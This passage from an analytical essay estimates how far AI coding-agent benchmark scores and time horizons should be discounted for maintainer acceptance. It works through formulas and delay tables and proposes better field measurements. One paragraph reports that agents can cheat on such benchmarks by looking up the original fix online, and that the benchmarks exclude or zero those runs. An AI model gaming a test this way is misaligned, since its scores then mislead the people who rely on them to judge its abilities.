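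The 49.1% is an average score. No patch can score more than 100%, so the share of patches that passed every blocker must be at least as high. The figure estimates the share of attempts on these tasks that maintainers would accept and is not a discount factor, so multiplying it by METR's 0.58 would count the same problems twice.

FrontierCode still differs from blind review because tests, scripts and language models apply the criteria that maintainers wrote, so the result depends on whether those criteria capture everything a maintainer would notice. The published scores also cover only models, so there is no human baseline like METR's 68%. Cognition reports that in 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged. Some merged human changes might therefore fail the benchmark too, which would make an agent's 49% look better by comparison.

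The move to version 2.0 lowered some models' scores much more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, a ratio of 0.83. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, a ratio of 0.40. The tasks changed as well as the grading, so these ratios do not measure the effect of stricter standards alone. But using one model's ratio to predict the other's score would give a result off by a factor of about two.

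The results also count against the claim that models have stopped improving. The Decoder reported that, on the 50 hardest tasks in the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%. Models released after METR's sample ended have therefore kept improving when the grading includes code quality.

Agents can cheat on this kind of benchmark by finding the original fix online. METR excluded several attempts from its 2025 trial for this reason. Since version 1.1, FrontierCode has given a zero to runs that consulted sources containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

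### Why merge rates on GitHub are higher

The maintainers in METR's study accepted about 23% of all the agents' attempts, while people merged 71.5% of the agent PRs opened in AIDev's repositories with more than 100 stars. The whole difference could be due to people screening agents' work before opening a PR and repairing it before merging.

A hypothetical agent makes 100 attempts, 23 of which maintainers would accept as they stand. If its user discards 40 of the other 77, 60 pull requests reach GitHub. If feedback then makes 19 of the remaining 37 acceptable, maintainers merge 42 of the 60, or 70%. This merge rate is three times that of the agent in METR's study, although the hypothetical agent is no better. METR's maintainers could not record whether feedback made a patch acceptable, because a request for changes counted as a refusal.

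The people deciding whether to merge also have different interests. On GitHub, the developer who gave the agent the task usually merges the result, and wants the problem solved. METR's maintainers reviewed fixes for issues their projects had resolved long ago, so they gained nothing by accepting one. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, which may have encouraged them to look harder for faults. Normalising removes this effect only if they were equally strict with the golden patches.

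The projects and tasks also differ. Scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest are mature projects with many users, and the benchmark contains no documentation-only changes. But METR's reviewers did not reject patches for missing tests, as a maintainer on GitHub might.

Copilot's pull requests in 2025 are the closest match to METR's design, because Copilot usually opened them before anyone had seen the code. Based on the closed pull requests that Peralta and colleagues classified by hand, an estimated 24% of Copilot's were merged without visible help, almost the same as METR's 23%. The agreement could be chance, since the Copilot estimate is based on 49 merged pull requests, and the models and tasks were different.

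## Applying a discount to forecasts of software automation

Multiplying a benchmark score of 90% by 0.58, METR's normalised estimate of the discount factor, gives 52%. Forecasters usually want a date, and many estimate it by extending the trend in time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of attempts). A discount shortens the horizon, which delays the forecast date when AI can do work of a given length.

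### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. The curve can be written as

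success rate on tasks of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

These are averages across tasks, not the odds on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

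*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, contains METR's latest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is faster than from 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

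A 40-hour work week is only a rough value for the horizon. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but the human times for these are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The growth rate seems more reliable than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

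### From a discount to a delay

Suppose maintainers would accept each successful attempt with probability d. The share of usable attempts is then d times the success rate, and the discounted horizon is the length at which this share is 50%:

d / (1 + (t/h)^k) = 1/2

Solving for t gives

discounted horizon = h × (2d − 1)^(1/k)

To convert this into a delay, count how many doublings it takes to get back to h and multiply by the doubling time. These are the results for h = 40 hours, k = 1 and a doubling time of 3.6 months:

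| Discount factor d | Discounted horizon | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32 hours | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 24 hours | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 16 hours | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 8 hours | 8.4 |
| 0.55 | 4 hours | 12.0 |
| 0.51 | 48 minutes | 20.3 |
| 0.5 or less | none | no date |

If the trend continues, the undiscounted horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours in about July 2027. A discount factor of 0.8 delays that to about September 2027, and a factor of 0.6 to about March 2028. The discount doesn't change the doubling time, so a given factor delays every milestone by the same number of months.

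The delay is very sensitive to d near 0.5. Lowering d from 0.9 to 0.8 adds a month and a half, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.51 adds a year. The naive discounts from the large GitHub counts range from 0.55 to 1.66, which implies anything from a 12-month delay to an advance of more than four months, because the formula lengthens the horizon when the factor is above 1.

The delay also depends on the steepness of the curve and the speed of progress. If k is 0.5 instead of 1, the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and every delay in the table doubles. If k stays at 1 but the doubling time is seven months, close to the older trend, a factor of 0.6 means a delay of 16 months.

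Some forecasters use an 80% horizon because a 50% failure rate is too high for most jobs. An 80% horizon exists only if d is above 0.8. With k = 1, d = 0.9 cuts the 80% horizon in half, from 10 hours to 5, but cuts the 50% horizon by only a fifth.

### Where a constant factor breaks down

A constant discount factor d limits success to at most d on tasks of every length. With d = 0.58, maintainers would reject 42% of an agent's one-line fixes no matter how good the agent became. With d = 0.5, no future model would have a positive horizon, even if it passed every test on tasks that take a person a year.

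METR's study with maintainers shows that the formula can fail. The maintainers' acceptance rate for passing patches was 39% before normalisation, so the formula predicts that no model should have a horizon. But when METR fitted new curves to the maintainers' decisions, all five models still had one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2. At the current doubling time, these falls correspond to delays of about 9.5 and 15 months.

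Both delays are rough estimates. METR had to extrapolate because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and it couldn't tell whether the maintainers' horizon was growing more slowly than the tests' horizon. The same ratio between two horizons can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Most of the fall from 50 minutes to 8 lies in that range, so the fall probably represents less than 9.5 months of progress. The conversion into months should work better for horizons of many hours, which are outside that range.

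An alternative to a constant factor is to reduce the odds of success by the same proportion at every length, which statisticians call a shift in log-odds. If review multiplies the odds by c, the new horizon is

discounted horizon = h × c^(1/k)

This is positive whenever c is positive. We can estimate c from METR's averages if we ignore differences in task length. The models passed the tests on 57.6% of attempts, which is odds of 1.36. Maintainers accepted about 33% of all attempts after normalisation, which is odds of 0.50, so c is 0.37. The table compares the two methods with k = 1. The last two columns show the share of attempts that each method predicts will be usable for a later model that scores 90%.

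| Acceptance rate in METR's study | Delay, constant factor | Delay, odds | At 90%, constant factor | At 90%, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, normalised | 9.5 months | 5.2 months | 52% | 77% |
| 23%, not normalised | no date | 8.0 months | 35% | 66% |

Both methods fit METR's averages exactly but give very different predictions. A constant factor is better if maintainers refuse patches for reasons unrelated to difficulty, for example because they don't want the feature or a colleague has already fixed the bug. The odds method is better if they refuse patches because of mistakes and poor design, which should become rarer on a given task as agents improve.

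A third possibility is that d falls as tasks get longer, because a larger change gives a reviewer more to object to. Suppose maintainers accept nearly all passing work on short tasks and half of it on 10-hour tasks, following a curve of the same shape as the one for success. An agent with a benchmark horizon of 40 hours then has a usable horizon of 7.0 hours, which means a delay of 9 months. If the benchmark horizon doubles to 80 hours and the maintainers' curve stays the same, the usable horizon rises only to 8.2 hours and the delay grows to 12 months. The usable horizon cannot exceed 10 hours unless acceptance improves. If the task length at which maintainers accept half of passing work also doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would stay at 9 months.

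A forecaster therefore needs to know both the current acceptance rate and how it changes over time. METR's estimate of that trend was too noisy to be conclusive.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies can measure how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four human hours in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

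A curve through each month's two rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives rough horizons for this work:

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

METR's horizon of about 40 hours is 18 times the October figure, a difference of about 15 months of progress. With k = 1, METR's curve predicts success rates of 93% and 88% for the two ranges. Dividing OpenAI's rates by these gives factors of 0.49 and 0.40. Both are below 0.5, so the constant-factor formula would give no horizon, even though agents finished nearly half of the shorter tasks. The factor is also lower for the longer tasks, as the third model assumes.

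Researchers' tasks differ from METR's in other ways besides the standard for success, and two rates are little data for fitting a curve. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they fall far outside the two-to-eight-hour range.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same OpenAI data to argue that popular forecasts are far too optimistic. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. At the current doubling time, horizons take about 18 months to grow 33-fold. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

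The figures in the table support this for the 80% horizon but much less for the 50% horizon. From March to October, the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. That means the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. Agents seem to have improved more on long tasks than in reliability on short ones.

One of the objections Naam lists to his own argument is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If so, a constant factor is the right way to model them. If 10% of tasks are impossible, success can't exceed 90%, and the 80% horizon is half what it would otherwise be. If 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon. People would fail at those tasks too, so without a human success rate on the same work, the comparison makes agents look worse than they are.

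### Whether forecasters use a discount

No published forecast from the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI or METR appears to use GitHub merge rates, or to multiply time horizons by the share of work that maintainers would accept. METR came closest by calculating time horizons from its maintainers' decisions, but it didn't extend them into a forecast. Naam's comparison uses companies' success rates and contains no merge data.

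Forecasters use undiscounted horizons. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, used the trend to predict the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. She was predicting the benchmark result itself, so a discount would not have improved her forecast. But anyone reading it as a forecast of usable work would need to apply one. A factor of 0.8 lowers the median to 14 hours, just below her 20th percentile.

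In this case, progress was faster than the trend suggested. By March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. The work week reported in November is about 1.7 times her median. A discount of 0.8 also shortens a horizon by a factor of about 1.7, so the trend forecast's error was as large as the correction would have been.

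METR warns against reading time horizons as a measure of automation. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do. It also likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer. An experienced maintainer would finish many of the same tasks sooner, so an agent's horizon is shorter when measured in the maintainer's hours. This correction is separate from the discount for rejected work.

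Discounts for some kinds of work would be severe. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the organisation's standard for an employee. These results don't apply directly to bug fixes, but software jobs also involve deciding what to build and whether a result is good enough.

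### Why a merge rate from 2025 goes out of date

The academic counts of agent PRs end in 2025, and the models have changed a lot since then. In August 2025, METR measured a time horizon for GPT-5 that was about one seventeenth of the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. If the odds method is right, better models need a smaller discount, so a factor from 2025 would understate their usefulness. If acceptance improves more slowly than test results, the 2025 factor would overstate it.

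A forecaster watching a running total could easily miss a large change in the merge rate. LogicStar's dashboard lists 1,928,476 closed Codex PRs, of which people merged 93.4%. If people merged only 70% of the next 100,000 to close, the overall rate would fall only to 92.2%.

The tasks people give agents also change. Pinna and colleagues compared early and late periods and found that documentation's share of Claude Code's pull requests fell by 23 points while the share for new features rose by 18. At the average merge rate for each type of task, this shift would lower the overall merge rate by about 3.5 points, even if the agent did each type of task as well as before. Devin also moved towards new features, so they suggest that its rising merge rate may understate how much it improved. The shift for Claude Code is uncertain because the sample contains only 139 of its pull requests.

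Developers can also learn which tasks suit an agent. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's rising success rates could reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as stronger models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A team that delegated equal numbers of each would see 52% success. If it delegated four checks for every coding task instead, the rate would rise to 68%, even though the agent could do no more of the team's work than before.

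Product changes can have a similar effect. Copilot has newer options for discarding failures privately and for counting its own review as an approval. Both would tend to raise merge rates even if its code did not improve.

Maintainers can also change the merge rate by restricting who may submit, as some projects have done. If a project merges 80 of 100 agent PRs from regular contributors and 30 of 100 from strangers, its merge rate is 55%. Barring strangers from submitting would raise the rate to 80% without any change in the agents or the project's standards. A rule against AI-written code could lower the rate if people kept submitting it and maintainers closed it unread.

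### Comparing merges with software releases

Counting finished software avoids some of these problems. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Merge rates can't reveal this difference, because a project can merge every change and still not release more often.

It is tempting to turn the two figures into a discount. Activity at 2.8 times its old level and releases at 1.3 times give a ratio of 0.46, and the formula would then leave no horizon at all. But the ratio mixes the quality of the code with everything else a release requires. If coding used to take 36% of the work behind a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, the whole process would speed up by

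1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3

even if every line were usable. The remaining time would go to planning, review, testing and coordination. Developers may also put more changes into each release, or spend the extra effort on code that never ships.

The releases figure still matters for forecasts of automation, because an agent that writes usable code for every task would not automate software development if most of the work lay in other stages. A forecaster who has already discounted for refused patches would need a separate estimate for those stages, and also applying the 0.46 would count some of the same failures twice.

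### What a usable field estimate would record

A better estimate would count every attempt an agent makes at a task, including those that the user stopped or discarded before opening a pull request. Each record would also identify the exact model version and the software that directs it, so that researchers could match the result to the right benchmark score.

How tasks are chosen matters as much, because if developers choose them, a rising success rate could mean only that the developers have become better at choosing. Researchers could instead draw tasks at random from a team's list of open work and give them to agents whether or not they look suitable. If developers do choose, the record should also show which tasks they kept for themselves. It should also give each task's length, estimated before the agent starts, because a discount that varies with length can change the forecast much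 more than a constant one.

Human minutes should include time spent writing instructions, reading discarded attempts, reviewing, repairing and waiting for checks that need supervision. A forecaster could then separate work that an agent finished alone from work that a developer rescued. The definition of success must also be clear. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the task under human supervision. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, The Rundown AI reports. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that agents finished without help, so the two percentages can't be compared.

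A qualified reviewer who didn't assign the task and doesn't know who wrote the code should decide whether to accept the work. The reviewer could record one decision on the first attempt and another after a fixed amount of feedback. A later check for reverts and bug fixes would catch some mistakes the reviewer missed.

People should do a random share of the same tasks without AI help and send their work to the same reviewers. This would show how often reviewers reject good work and how many of the tasks were impossible. It would be expensive because each human attempt at a 40-hour task takes about a week, and a team might have to finish some tasks twice.

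If the discount is near 0.5, a precise estimate of the delay requires many attempts. With 500 passing attempts, of which reviewers accept 60%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. In the constant-factor formula with k = 1, that margin puts the delay between 6.5 and 11 months. If reviewers accept 80%, the same number of attempts gives a narrower range of 2 to 3.3 months.
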